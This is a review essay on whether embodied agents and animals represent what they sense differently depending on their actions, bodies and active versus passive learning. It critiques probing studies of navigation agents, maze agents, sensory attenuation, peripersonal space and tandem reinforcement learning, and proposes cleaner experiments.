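If a network puts closed doors and bare walls in the same cluster, it may still represent the difference between them. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this with image classifiers. They merged the ten classes of an image dataset into five pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, had the same label. The trained network's features formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each contained two smaller clusters. A clustering algorithm found these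 smaller clusters without the original labels. A linear classifier trained on these groups then identified the original ten classes in new images with 93% accuracy, almost as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

A CDNV near zero therefore means that differences within a cluster are small compared with the distances between clusters. A linear probe can still detect these differences if they are consistent, because it can give them a large weight.

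An agent's hidden states can also hold information that its chosen action does not reveal. When Garcin and colleagues separated the actor from the critic, the actor's hidden states contained 37% more information about future reward than the shared network's, even though the actor no longer had to predict it. Luo and colleagues tested language models on WebShop, a simulated shopping website. In 39.8% to 43.9% of the states they evaluated, a linear readout of the hidden state ranked the actions correctly although the model chose a wrong one.

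A useful test for our robot would use only data from moments when it drives forward, and train a probe at each layer to tell open doors from empty corridor. If the probes worked in the middle layers but failed near the output, the network would be representing the two differently and discarding the difference once it had selected an action. If the probes failed from the early layers onward, even though a probe on the raw image succeeded, grouping by action would have reached the network's visual processing. Any failure should be confirmed with a flexible probe, since a simple one can miss a difference that is still represented.

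## Does what an agent has just done change how it registers what it senses?

Small simulated agents combine their recent actions with what they sense. One trained network responds less to an object's movement when its own arm is moving the object. It is still unclear whether an agent encodes the same input differently depending on its last action, because none of the experiments on these agents used cross-action decoding on matched states.

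### Detecting a collision without a collision sensor

The blind agent that Wijmans and colleagues trained has to infer collisions from its own movement, and the same reading means different things after different actions. If its position barely changes after it tries to drive forward, something is in the way. A turn should not change its position, so the same reading after a turn does not indicate a collision.

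The network receives its previous action as an input, its efference copy, but its heading also reveals what that action was. Every turn changes the heading by ten degrees, the sensors and movements have no noise, and the only action besides turning and driving forward, "stop", ends the journey. If the heading has stayed the same, the agent must have tried to drive forward. The probe that detects collisions with 98% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network uses its efference copy.

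Wijmans and colleagues found that the ten units most informative about collisions were enough to detect them with 96% accuracy. The activity of these units also formed separate clusters for left and right turns, which detecting a collision doesn't require, so the same few units carry both the action and its result. But a network that stored the action and its result side by side, without one affecting the other, would produce the same clusters, so this finding doesn't show that the action changes how the network registers the collision.

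A replay test could show whether the network uses the efference copy, its record of the previous action, to register a collision. Researchers would change that record to "turn left" just after a wall had blocked the agent. If the probe then no longer detected a collision, the network would be relying on the copy.

One of Wijmans and colleagues' own experiments comes closer to this. They gave a second agent the first agent's memory and set the second agent's position and heading readings to zero. Its previous action was then its only new information at each step, and it received no signal when a wall blocked it. It still often completed journeys of up to five metres, so it could track its position from its own commands. However, they had trained it for this task, with an extra reward for turning towards the goal. The result shows that such a network can learn to rely on an efference copy,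 but the original agent may not.

### What the memory keeps

The blind agent's state also depends on what it did much earlier. Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory by resetting the network and feeding in only the most recent observations. The agent almost never reached the goal with one observation, and its performance kept improving until it had about a thousand observations, or 89 metres of travel.

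To find out what this memory contains, the researchers let one agent complete a journey and copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design, which they had trained to start with such memories. The second agent then made the same journey. Its path efficiency (the length of the shortest route as a percentage of the length of the route taken, with failures counting as zero) was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

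The transplanted memory seems to account for only about 13 points of this 22-point gain. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path, were about 13 points less efficient than those with the trained memory. The second agent also attempted only the 95% of journeys that the first had completed, which may explain some of the remaining gain.

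The second agent did equally well when it travelled from the goal back to the start, so the memory is more than a list of moves to repeat. It also cut out detours. Wijmans and colleagues checked 216 journeys by hand and found that 62% contained at least one loop, with an average length of 101 steps. On journeys where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the way back. This suggests that the second agent sometimes crossed floor the first had not, although 0.32 metres is little more than one step.

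Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to use the agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area that either covered. The average score was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same path. Training had made the memory much more informative about the layout, though the plans were still rough.

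Other decoders estimated the agent's earlier positions from its memory. For positions a hundred steps back, they were wrong by 1.0 metre on average, compared with 3.2 metres when they received the memory from a different journey. Their errors were larger for positions on detours, so how much the agent retains about a place seems to depend on whether going there helped it reach the goal. Past action would then affect which facts stay in memory, but those facts could still be encoded the same way whatever the agent had done.

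The evidence for maps is much weaker in agents that can see. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, and the result depended on how they scored it:

| Score | Trained agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true floor plan | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy, with free and blocked space weighted equally | 61.8% | 53.1% |

They suggest that an agent with a camera can look at the details when it needs them, so its memory may hold only a sparse layout, such as which places connect. Most robots have cameras, so findings about the blind agent's memory may not apply to them.

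### A model of the maze or a record of the route?

A decoder can draw a floor plan from a memory that records only a blind agent's own movements, because each successful step shows free floor and each collision shows an obstacle. A decoder given the positions and collisions directly might have drawn equally good plans, but Wijmans and colleagues did not report this comparison. The shortcuts are better evidence for a map, although the second agent might have found them by combining a record of the route with general experience of houses, such as that the middle of a room is usually free.

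The two are easier to separate in an agent that sees things it doesn't touch. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained an agent on random 10 × 10 mazes with about 30% of the squares blocked. It saw only its own square and the eight around it. When it reached the goal, the researchers returned it to the start with its memory intact so that it could find a better route. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

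This agent does not receive a copy of its own action commands (an efference copy) as input, but if it always takes the most probable action, its memory can still retain information about what it did.

Li and Liu turned each path into a small picture that was bright along the route and faded with distance from it. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds successive pairs of weighted sums, one of hidden units and one of pixels, that rise and fall together. The first ten pairs had correlations above 0.8.

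This result is weaker evidence for a model of the maze than it may seem. To collect the hidden states, Li and Liu started the network from random states, fed it fixed sequences of observations, and kept only the runs in which its actions matched the known path. Any network that passes this filter must have hidden states related to the path, because those states produced the matching actions. The method is also flexible enough to find a correlation of about 0.5 between unrelated sets of data with 4,000 samples, 128 units and 441 pixels, unless researchers test it on fresh samples.

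For comparison, Li and Liu built a random network in which part of the hidden state was constrained to produce the right actions. The paper's main text reports correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 for this network, but a figure caption describes strong correlations in the first few pairs, followed by a rapid drop. If the caption is right, producing the right actions is enough to explain the strongest correlations, though not the later ones.

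They also intervened. They took the hidden state that went with the best route through a maze, inserted it into the agent, and measured how long the agent took to settle on a good route. In some runs they also replaced part of the inserted state with random values. The "key dimensions" are those most correlated with the path pictures:

| Intervention | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| None | about 250 steps |
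| Insert the best route's hidden state | about 50 steps |
| Insert it, but randomise everything except the key dimensions | about 50 steps |
| Insert it, but randomise the key dimensions | about 250 steps |

According to the paper's introduction, perturbing the key dimensions doubled path length and halved success, but the results section gives no numbers for either. In the table of times, randomising these dimensions cancelled the benefit of the inserted state but did not make the agent slower than usual. The experiment therefore shows only that the key dimensions can carry useful information about the current maze, which could be just a stored route.

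A better test would use two mazes in which the agent takes the same path but sees a wall beside it in different places. A model of the maze would then differ between the two even though a record of the agent's moves would be the same. Researchers could also train a probe to detect the wall using cases where the agent reached a square by one route, then test the probe on cases where it reached the same square by another.

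### Using an action without keeping a record of it

A robot's camera may record the same image of an opening door whether the robot pushed it or somebody pulled it from the other side. To tell the difference, the robot needs to take its own action into account. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* notes that even relatively simple animals have circuits for this, but that such biological principles are not central to the development of embodied AI.

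Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied the problem in a very small system. A network with 192 recurrent units predicts the next values of four noisy, wave-like signals. Its action *a* adds 2*a* to the first signal and leaves the other three alone. Ye trained two predictors on the network's state, only one of which also received the action, and defined

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

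In five runs of the best-performing version, including the action as an input reduced prediction error by 84% on average. When Ye set the action input to zero but let the action affect the signal as usual, the error of the predictor that had relied on that input rose about 17-fold.

Ye argues that a network can use its action in this way without holding a readable record of having acted, and calls this the "encoding gap". To test for a record, Ye switched the actions on and off and trained a network to distinguish moments when it was acting, moments up to 50 steps after it had stopped, and longer periods of inactivity. A linear probe on the network's state identified only 12.3% of the moments just after the network had stopped acting. Making the actions 50% stronger raised this by 1.9 percentage points, and a more flexible probe did worse than the linear one.

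The gap narrowed when Ye gave the network one more input, a running trace of its recent actions:

τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t − 1) + 0.05 |a(t)|

With this input, the probe identified 56.5% of the moments. Once the network stops acting, the trace shrinks by 5% at every step, to about 8% of its earlier value after 50 steps, so the new input itself indicates how recently the network acted. This could explain the improvement more simply than Ye's interpretation that implicit knowledge became explicit. A probe trained on the trace alone would show how much the network adds.

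Ye names four conditions that are together sufficient to close the gap:

- The network's state persists and is never reset.
- Its actions affect its later input.
- It receives feedback about its own actions, such as the trace.
- It learns to perceive before it learns to act.

The evidence for the last condition is the weakest. Learning in this order raised the probe's score to 66.3%, while learning both together gave 21.5%, 40.3% or 60.5%, depending on the learning rate. Most of the results come from a single run, so the difference between 60.5% and 66.3% could easily be due to chance. Ye describes this order as the most robust route, but not the only one.

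It is also unclear whether one network shows both halves of the gap. Ye's first evidence that a network can adjust to its own effects comes from a version that generated its own actions, whereas the version that scored 12.3% received random actions from outside. In the later experiments on agency gain, one predictor received the action directly, so the network's state did not need to contain it. Accordingly, removing the trace hardly changed the benefit of knowing the action (81.1% without the trace, 80.7% with it).

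The effect of an efference copy in our robot therefore depends on where the copy enters the network. If it goes only to a part that predicts the next image, it can improve the predictions without affecting how the robot represents the door. If it enters the memory, it could change that representation.

Another of Ye's experiments examines why a network keeps a record of its actions. Ye trained two networks to encode whether an action was currently under way. One generated the action from its own state, and the other received noise with the same mean, variance and correlation over time. Both learned to encode it with over 90% accuracy. After Ye removed the training signal, accuracy was 94.9% in the first network but only 53.9% in the second. Ye concludes that a network maintains this record only while the record helps with prediction. However, all the weights were frozen during this last phase,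 so learning could not have preserved or discarded the record according to its usefulness. The difference must come from how the two fixed networks responded to new input.

Even if an agent detects its own effects, its later behaviour may stay the same. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt Ye's comparison in an agent that could choose an immediately attractive action with a harmful delayed effect. Two versions detected their own effects equally well, but only one used self-caused outcomes to update its long-term parameters. After Han cleared the agents' memory of individual events, the version with updates avoided the harmful action in all 40 runs, and the other in none. Removing the efference copy also eliminated this lasting avoidance. Both results follow largely from the design, because only the long-term parameters could retain learning once the memory was cleared,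 and the update rule multiplied each change by a measure of whether the agent had caused the outcome.

### Responding less to self-caused movement

People find it hard to tickle themselves, and more generally a sensation feels weaker when they cause it, an effect called sensory attenuation. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the sensation from a copy of the motor command, called an efference copy, and subtracts that prediction from the incoming signal.

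Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, trained networks in which a similar effect developed without a copy of the motor command. Each network controlled a simulated three-joint arm and received the joint angles and the position of a red object. The object moved with the hand in one context and independently in the other.

The researchers controlled for movement itself by using the same arm movements and object paths in both contexts. They recorded 24 arm movements and calculated where the hand would be in each. For the independent context, they shuffled which object path went with which arm movement. Across the training data, the two contexts therefore differed only in whether the object's path matched the arm movement.

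The network has areas for each sense, an association area that connects them, and an executive area that represents the context. The sensory and association areas form an expectation before each new sensation and revise it afterwards. Training reduces the sum

F = ½ (x − x̂)² + Σ W · D(revised ‖ expected)

Here *x* is the sensation and x̂ is the network's prediction of it. D measures how far each area has revised its expectation, and W sets the penalty for such revisions. The network also learns how precise each expectation should be. If an expectation is very precise, a surprising sensation changes it only slightly.

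After training, the sensory areas revised their expectations less when the object moved with the hand than when it moved independently (p = 0.008 across ten networks). Idei and colleagues explain that when the hand and the object move together, the association area can represent a single cause for both. The sensory areas then have little to add, so their expectations become precise and their responses small. When the object moves independently, the sensory areas have to follow the hand and the object separately.

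In the tests, the object followed new paths in the independent context, so unfamiliarity might have caused some of the larger responses. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the difference also developed on the training data, where both contexts used the same paths.

The attenuation weakened when the researchers removed the executive area's variable or lowered the penalty for revisions in the sensory areas. With the lower penalty, the network predicted its training data more accurately, so good prediction doesn't guarantee attenuation. The researchers tried 10, 15 and 20 units per area and used 15, which gave the largest effect, so the effect may be smaller in other networks.

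This is the best evidence among these studies that an agent's own movement changes its response to something it senses. But the smaller response doesn't necessarily mean that the sensory area encodes the object's position differently. It might encode the position in the same way but more weakly, or the association area might encode it instead. To check, researchers could train a probe to decode the object's position from each area while the object moves independently, then test the probe while the object moves with the hand.

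### Managing self-caused input through behaviour

An agent can also cope with self-caused sensations without predicting them or changing how it represents them. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, simulated a robot with two wheels, two light sensors and a network of ten neurons. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find networks that drove the robot to a light and kept it there. Each motor also interfered with the sensor on its own side, so the sensor reading was

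s′ = ½ ψ(m) + ½ s

where *s* is the effect of the light, *m* is the motor's activity and ψ is the interference. Suppose the interference is the square of the motor's activity. A motor running at 0.8 then adds 0.32 to the reading. If the sensor reads 0.82, a network with a copy of the motor command could subtract 0.32 and recover the light's contribution of 0.5. The design made this possible, because the motor neurons had connections back to the rest of the network. In the best networks that evolved, however, Garner and Egbert found other solutions:

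| Interference | Solution that evolved |
|---|---|
| Appears only when a motor runs above about half power | Keep the left motor below half power, and let the right motor interfere only when the left sensor is watching the light |
| Grows with the square of the motor's activity | Keep the left motor fairly quiet, and run the right motor hard just when the light is already stimulating the right sensor |
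| Oscillates, and faster when the motor works harder | Respond to the slower changes that the light causes |

The first solution made the robot slower, even though selection rewarded speed. Subtracting the interference would have let it move as fast as its ancestors, which had evolved without interference.

In the second case, the robot came to depend on interference from its own motors to steer. When Garner and Egbert removed the interference, the robot successfully approached the light from only 2 of 12 starting arrangements, and stayed near it in only one of those.

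These agents are very simple, and evolution began with networks that could already find the light when there was no interference. A small change in how the robot moved may have been easier to reach than a new mechanism for prediction. Garner and Egbert accept the objection that the task was too easy to need an internal model. They regard this as their main point, since it shows that coping with self-caused input does not always require one. They grant that an agent may need a prediction to distinguish two identical sensations. But an agent that controls its own movements can often avoid that situation.

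A robot that works this way might show no sign of an action-dependent code, even though its perception depends heavily on what it does. Replaying recordings to its network would not reveal the solution either, because the robot's movements would no longer affect the interference.

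## Does the representation change with the body and the actions available?

Carrying the wide crate changes what our robot can do at a door, but not how the door looks. Trained networks develop representations that fit the body they control. But in most of the experiments, the network either received a description of the body as an input or had only one body. It is therefore unclear whether a different body changes how a network represents the same object, and the closest evidence comes from monkeys.

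### Why value forms a field around the hand

Iriki's group recorded macaque neurons that respond to touch on the hand and to objects near it, and similar neurons exist for other parts of the body. Neuroscientists call the region around the body peripersonal space. Bufacchi and Iannetti (2018), in *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, argue that such responses reflect how much it matters to touch the object or avoid it, so they should fade gradually with distance and also depend on what the animal can do. This differs from the common description of peripersonal space as a bubble that objects are either inside or outside. Their example is someone facing a crocodile. If there is a tree nearby, climbing becomes more relevant as the crocodile approaches, unless the crocodile is in the way. Without a tree, climbing is irrelevant and running away matters more.

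Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, in *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, tested the idea on simulated agents. In their simplest world, an object falls towards a body part and the agent earns a reward if they touch. The agent learns Q(*s*, *a*), the future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it updates this estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

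Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose touching the object gives a reward of 1, α is 0.5, γ is 0.8, and the agent's hand can only stay where it is. If the object is one row above the hand, it lands on the hand at the next step. Over repeated updates, the value of staying therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and approaches 1. If the object is two rows above the hand, staying gives no reward at the next step but leads to a state whose value approaches 1, so the value of staying approaches 0.8. If the object is in any other column, it never touches the hand, and the value of staying is 0.

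Now suppose that the hand can also move one column left or right each time the object falls one row. The update assumes that the agent will choose the best action next time, so staying still has value now if the hand can reach the object's column later:

| Object's height | Value of staying if the hand can't move (object 0, 1, 2 columns away) | Value of staying if the hand can move (object 0, 1, 2 columns away) |
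|---|---|---|
| 3 rows | 0.64, 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 |
| 2 rows | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 |
| 1 row | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The extra moves widen the field of value above the hand from a narrow column to a wedge. Unpredictable objects also widen it. If the object is equally likely to fall straight down, down and left, or down and right, then one that starts two rows up and one column to the side has a 2/9 chance of hitting a hand that can't move. Staying is then worth 0.8 × 2/9, or about 0.18, compared with 0.27 when the object starts directly above.

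In this simple world, extra moves widen the field for objects worth touching but narrow it for harmful ones. Suppose that contact with a harmful object gives a reward of −1 and the object falls straight down from two rows above the hand. If the hand can't move, staying has a value of −0.8. If it can move, staying has a value of 0, because the hand can still dodge at the next step.

### Units that follow the limb

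Bufacchi and colleagues then trained neural networks to estimate these values from the positions of the object and the body. When a network controlled two body parts at once, a "limb" and a "face", some of its units responded most to objects near the limb and others to objects near the face. When the limb moved, the limb units' fields moved with it, as they do in macaques. The share of units with such fields increased with depth in the network, from 28% to 68%.

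This increase is expected, because the network outputs values that depend on how far the object is from the body, so the layers just before the output have to reflect that distance. A field that follows the limb also doesn't show that the available actions matter, because the network receives the limb's position as an input and could simply be calculating where the object is relative to the limb. *Computational models of peripersonal space representation* (Bertoni, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier network of Bertoni's that developed limb-centred responses without choosing actions or earning rewards, only by strengthening connections between units that were active together.

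Tools provide a more direct test because they change what an agent can reach. In Bufacchi and colleagues' simulations, the fields extended along a tool only after the agent had trained with one that helped it touch objects. The agent also earned a reward during this training when the object reached the tip of the tool, so the result shows that the fields depend on what the agent has learned to gain from contact. Researchers could isolate the effect of having the tool available by training one network both with and without it, giving the network an input that indicates which case applies, and comparing its responses to an object in the same place.

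Other evidence suggests that fields can expand without any new action. Bertoni and colleagues describe a model in which repeatedly pairing touch on the hand with a distant sight or sound was enough to extend the field. The same pairing later extended the field in healthy people. In one patient, the effect of using a tool persisted whether or not the patient was holding it, but the visual fields of Iriki's macaques did not expand when they merely held the rake.

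A network trained both to catch rewarding objects and to avoid harmful ones tended to develop separate clusters of units for the two tasks. This was more likely if its layers narrowed towards the output, which forces the network to condense information. Macaque brains have a similar division between areas linked to defence and areas linked to reaching and grasping. If the network uses different units to represent the same object position in the two tasks, a probe trained on catching could fail on avoidance. But the clusters alone don't show that the network represents position separately for each task, since both clusters could share an earlier code for position.

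Bufacchi and colleagues fitted their model to 21 published experiments from eight research groups. The findings included larger fields for faster objects and responses that depend more strongly on distance when an object matters more. That is an impressive range for one principle, but other models can explain several of the same findings. For example, one attributes the effect of speed to neurons responding less during prolonged stimulation. In a review, Bertoni and colleagues argue that neural network models have so many adjustable parameters that confirming a new prediction is much stronger evidence than reproducing known results. Tucciarelli and Longo (2026), commenting on that review, add that models don't always learn the way humans or other animals do.

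### Values or percepts?

These units may represent the values of actions rather than what the agent perceives. If so, a field around the hand would give little evidence of how the agent represents the object itself.

Bufacchi and Iannetti largely accept this description. They call the fields mappings onto behaviour rather than representations of how stimuli are arranged. In a lecture also titled *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, Iannetti (2024) said that the usual measures "do not represent stimulus proximity". *On how value of actions (in the RL sense) can be coded* quotes a 2019 article where they say that a network for calculating values should receive its inputs from separate systems that estimate the state of the world. An agent could therefore have action-dependent values and an action-independent percept.

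However, Bufacchi and colleagues show that the fields contain more than the values the agent trained on. They took a network that had only learned to reach for rewarding objects and calculated weighted sums of the activity in its later layers. One sum closely reproduced the values that a different network had learned for avoiding threats. Another reproduced the probability that the object would hit the body within three steps, although the network had only learned from one step at a time. They conclude that the fields can serve as building blocks for a map of the space near the body.

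This makes the line between value and percept less sharp, but the result about impact is less surprising than it sounds, because if the hand can't move and contact earns a reward of 1, the value of staying is just the probability of a hit, discounted for the delay. The weighted sums are also linear probes, so they need the usual comparison with an untrained network, and they don't show that the agent uses the information.

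Bertoni and colleagues favour a different account, in which the brain learns regularities in how objects meet the body and uses them to predict contact. Bufacchi and Iannetti objected to earlier impact-prediction accounts in 2018 because these can't explain why responses also depend on whether a stimulus is pleasant or frightening, or on sideways movement that is unlikely to end in contact. Researchers could test whether an artificial agent's representation encodes impact or value by changing the reward for touching an object while keeping the object's path the same. The representation should change only if it encodes value.

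### Reading reachable floor from a navigation agent

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have cameras and move through simulated rooms. One had to find a named object, such as a bowl, and did so in 46% of episodes. The researchers made this agent and several comparison networks follow the same routes, which a person had chosen to include collisions and repeat visits. They trained a probe on the 512 units of each network's memory to predict whether the agent could stand at various spots around its position.

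For the nearest spot tested straight ahead, the predictions of the probe on the object-search agent had a correlation of 0.45 with whether the spot was reachable. Given one reachable spot and one blocked spot, the probe would rank them correctly about 75% of the time. It did worse for spots behind the agent. Probes on two untrained networks and on a trained agent that rarely found its target did much worse.

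Dwivedi and colleagues then removed units by fixing each one at its average activity. Removing the units most informative about reachability made the agent's routes less efficient but increased how often it found the target, perhaps because it explored more. Removing ten of the units that indicated whether the target was visible reduced efficiency far more than removing 50 reachability units. The agent therefore seems to use the reachability units somewhat, but to depend much more on the visibility units.

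By contrast, for agents that had to reach a given location and always received its distance and direction, probes could predict reachability even from untrained networks. This was partly because changes in the distance reading reveal where the agent has just been. But when the researchers replaced that reading with noise, training still did not improve the probe's predictions for the network whose image-processing layers came from an image classifier, apparently because those layers already provided enough information. It is unclear why the probe did so much worse on the untrained object-search network, which had the same image-processing layers. Removing 50 reachability units from one of the location-seeking agents had almost no effect on its performance.

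None of this shows that the representation depends on the body, because every agent had the same body. "Reachable" was therefore a fact about the room alone, like the position of a wall. If our robot trained both with and without its crate, researchers could record it in both conditions in front of a gap that it can pass only without the crate. The output of a probe for the gap's width should be the same with and without the crate, but the output of a probe for whether the robot can get through should change.

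### One policy for a thousand bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying their proportions, the number of knees on each leg and how far the joints could bend. It trained a single policy on 817 of them to imitate an expert policy for each body. It then mapped the policy's internal codes in two dimensions, placing similar codes close together. The codes formed separate clusters for humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots. Within each type, they also separated by the number of knees, with smaller groups for other differences in shape and movement.

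The policy receives a description of every joint as input, so its hidden state would differ between bodies even if it represented everything else in the same way. The codes also come from just before the part of the network that computes the joint movements, and a robot with more knees needs different movements. The clusters therefore show that the network distinguishes bodies, but not whether it represents, say, a command to walk forward differently in each one.

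A smaller change in the body would make a cleaner comparison. The researchers also ran the policy on a real four-legged robot with one rear knee restricted, and the robot walked with a stable limp. A simulated version could be tested with and without the restriction, starting from the same posture and given the same speed command. If the same probe for commanded speed worked in both cases, that would suggest that the policy adapts its movements without changing how it represents the command.

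### A test from monkeys

Giarrocco and Averbeck (2026), in *Embodied reinforcement learning in the primate cortico-basal ganglia system*, made this kind of comparison in macaques. The monkeys learned which stimuli led to rewards, and responded with an eye movement in some cases and an arm reach in others. The researchers recorded neurons in eight connected brain regions. The directions in neural activity that represented value were largely different for eye and arm movements, even in regions that researchers usually associate with a value code shared across movements. As a result, much less information about value remained when the researchers read it out across the two kinds of movement. This conflicts with the assumption, common in accounts of learning, that the brain has a single code for a stimulus's value whichever part of the body responds.

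This is cross-action decoding with eye and arm movements as the two contexts. It concerns the value of a stimulus, so it does not show whether the monkeys' brains also represented its appearance differently.

An equivalent experiment on a machine could answer both questions. Suppose a single policy controls two robots. One opens doors by driving into a coloured panel, and the other presses the panel with an arm. Only one of two colours opens the door, and the researchers switch the working colour every few dozen trials, so the network has to learn the colours' current values from experience.

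1. Give both robots the same camera view, with their bodies out of sight, and take them through the same sequence of colours, choices and outcomes.
2. Before each choice, show one colour in the centre of the image and record the hidden state. The robot doesn't yet know where the panels will be, so the colour's value can't simply stand for a planned movement to the left or right.
3. Train a linear probe on one robot's recordings to predict whether the colour currently opens the door, and test it on new blocks of trials from both robots.
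4. Train another probe in the same way to predict the colour itself.
5. Repeat the analysis after subtracting each robot's average hidden state, and again with an untrained network.

Suppose the value probe's accuracy falls from 90% on the robot it was trained on to 60% on the other, while the colour probe's falls only from 95% to 93%. With chance at 50%, the value probe loses 30/40 = 0.75 of its above-chance accuracy and the colour probe loses 2/45 = 0.04. The network would then represent a panel's appearance in the same way for both bodies but its value differently. If both probes failed even after the correction for a shift, the representation of what the robot sees would depend on the body too.

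To test whether the policy uses a shared code for value, the researchers could take the direction that represents "opens the door" in the driving robot and add it to the hidden state of the robot with the arm while that robot views the wrong colour. If the robot then chose that colour, and random directions of the same size did not have this effect, the two bodies would share at least part of a code that guides behaviour.

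The monkeys had both eyes and arms throughout, so only the movement they had to make changed. The closest match is a single robot with both a bumper and an arm. Researchers could lock its arm in some trials and block its wheels in others, and give the policy a signal indicating which it can use. The robot's shape and its view of the panel would stay the same, so any remaining loss would come from the change in available actions or from the signal. Presenting the signal in a second form with the same meaning would show how much the signal itself contributes.

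## Must an agent act to learn or perceive, or is watching enough?

An agent might have to act to learn a representation, even if the trained network represents a door the same way whatever the agent is doing. In experiments where one agent learns from another's experience, the agent that watched usually performs worse than the one that acted. But it can often catch up if the recordings include enough exploration, or if it gathers a small share of the data itself. It is much less clear whether the two agents represent what they see differently.

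### Two kittens, one set of views

In 1963, Held and Hein reared kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other along an equivalent path, so both received similar visual stimulation. The researchers tested whether each kitten reached out its paws towards an approaching surface, avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass, and blinked when an object came towards it. Across ten pairs, the active kittens responded normally and the passive ones failed the tests.

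The passive kitten had neither control over where it went nor motor signals that matched the changes in its view, so we can't conclude from the experiment that an animal must control its own movements to learn to see. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, point out that a robot need not lack both. When a person steers a robot to collect training data, the recordings can include the motor commands as well as the camera images. A robot that learns from these recordings is like a passive kitten that receives the active kitten's motor signals.

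Acting could help a learner in three ways. The learner can tell which of its movements produced each change in its view, it can look wherever it would learn most, and it discovers its mistakes by trying actions that it wrongly expects to work. The kitten experiment doesn't separate these advantages, but experiments on machines can.

### Knowing how the camera moved

Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, trained a network on video from a car and readings from its motion sensors. They sorted pairs of frames by whether the car moved forward, turned left or turned right between them. Like Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, they trained one matrix for each kind of movement, which converts the network's features for the first frame into its features for the second.

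They compared this with methods that ignored the motion readings and only required frames close together in time to have similar features. To see how useful the features were, they trained each network to recognise images from four to six labelled examples per category. For the toys in the table, they used photographs from known camera positions instead of driving video:

| Training | 25 toys | 4 types of street | 397 types of scene |
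|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Labelled images only | 25.1% | 41.8% | 0.70% |
| Also nearby views, without motion (best method) | 36.6% | 47.0% | 1.21% |
| Also nearby views, with motion | 38.5% | 50.6% | 1.31% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra images, but knowing the motion added a little more for toys and streets. For scenes, the difference was within the margin of error.

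Jayaraman and Grauman liken their network to the active kitten, but the network had no control over the car. Information about movement can therefore help a learner that doesn't control the movement, which fits the theoretical argument that a learner needs records of actions but not necessarily its own. However, the result may not explain why the passive kitten failed. The network received the car's measured motion, not the driver's commands, and a kitten in a carousel can also sense its own motion with its inner ear.

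Because this network processes one image at a time, its code for an image still doesn't depend on the movement that came before.

### Choosing where to look

In Sharafeldin, Imam and Choi (2023), in *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization*, a model sees a picture only through a few small patches. It looks at the location *l* that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. If *s* is the model's summary of the whole picture and H measures its uncertainty about *s*, the value of looking at *l* is

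V(l) = H(s now) − expected H(s after looking at l)

Suppose the picture is a handwritten digit that is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A patch on the left side of the digit would show whether the loops are closed, which gives up to 1 bit of information, while a patch in a blank corner would give none.

The researchers trained one perception model on patches chosen this way and another on random patches. They then gave both models patches chosen the first way and measured how much information the models' internal states contained about which digit was shown. They concluded that the quality of the representation depends on how the model selects where to look. A separate classifier was also generally more accurate when the model chose its patches than when the patches were random.

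This experiment usefully compares internal states, but the two models learned from different data. The digits were in the middle of the picture, and after a random first look, the model that chose its own patches almost always looked at the middle next. The model trained on random patches had less practice with such sequences, but the test used only chosen patches. Testing both models on random patches as well would show how much this affected the result. A third model could also be trained on a recording of the first model's chosen patches. If it learned an equally good representation, the benefit would come from having informative data rather than from choosing it.

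### The same data in the same order

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts the kittens' experiment to agents that play Atari games. In this "tandem" design, one of two agents plays, and both learn from recordings of its games. They use the same network design and variant of DQN, and train on identical batches of data in the same order. The recordings include the actions, so the passive agent lacks only control over the play. To measure what each agent has learned, the researchers have it play alone, without training on these test games.

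The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well from data that was sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to wrong guesses about actions that the active agent rarely takes. Suppose that at the door, driving forward is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0.2, but our robot's network estimates 1.1 for turning left. If the robot is active, it turns left, gets less than 1.1 and lowers its estimate. If it instead learns from recordings of another robot that drives straight through, the recordings contain few left turns. Little corrects the mistake, so our robot turns left when it finally drives itself.

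Several of their experiments support this explanation:

- The gap narrowed when the active agent took more random actions, which gave the passive agent more data on actions that seemed worse.
- The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.
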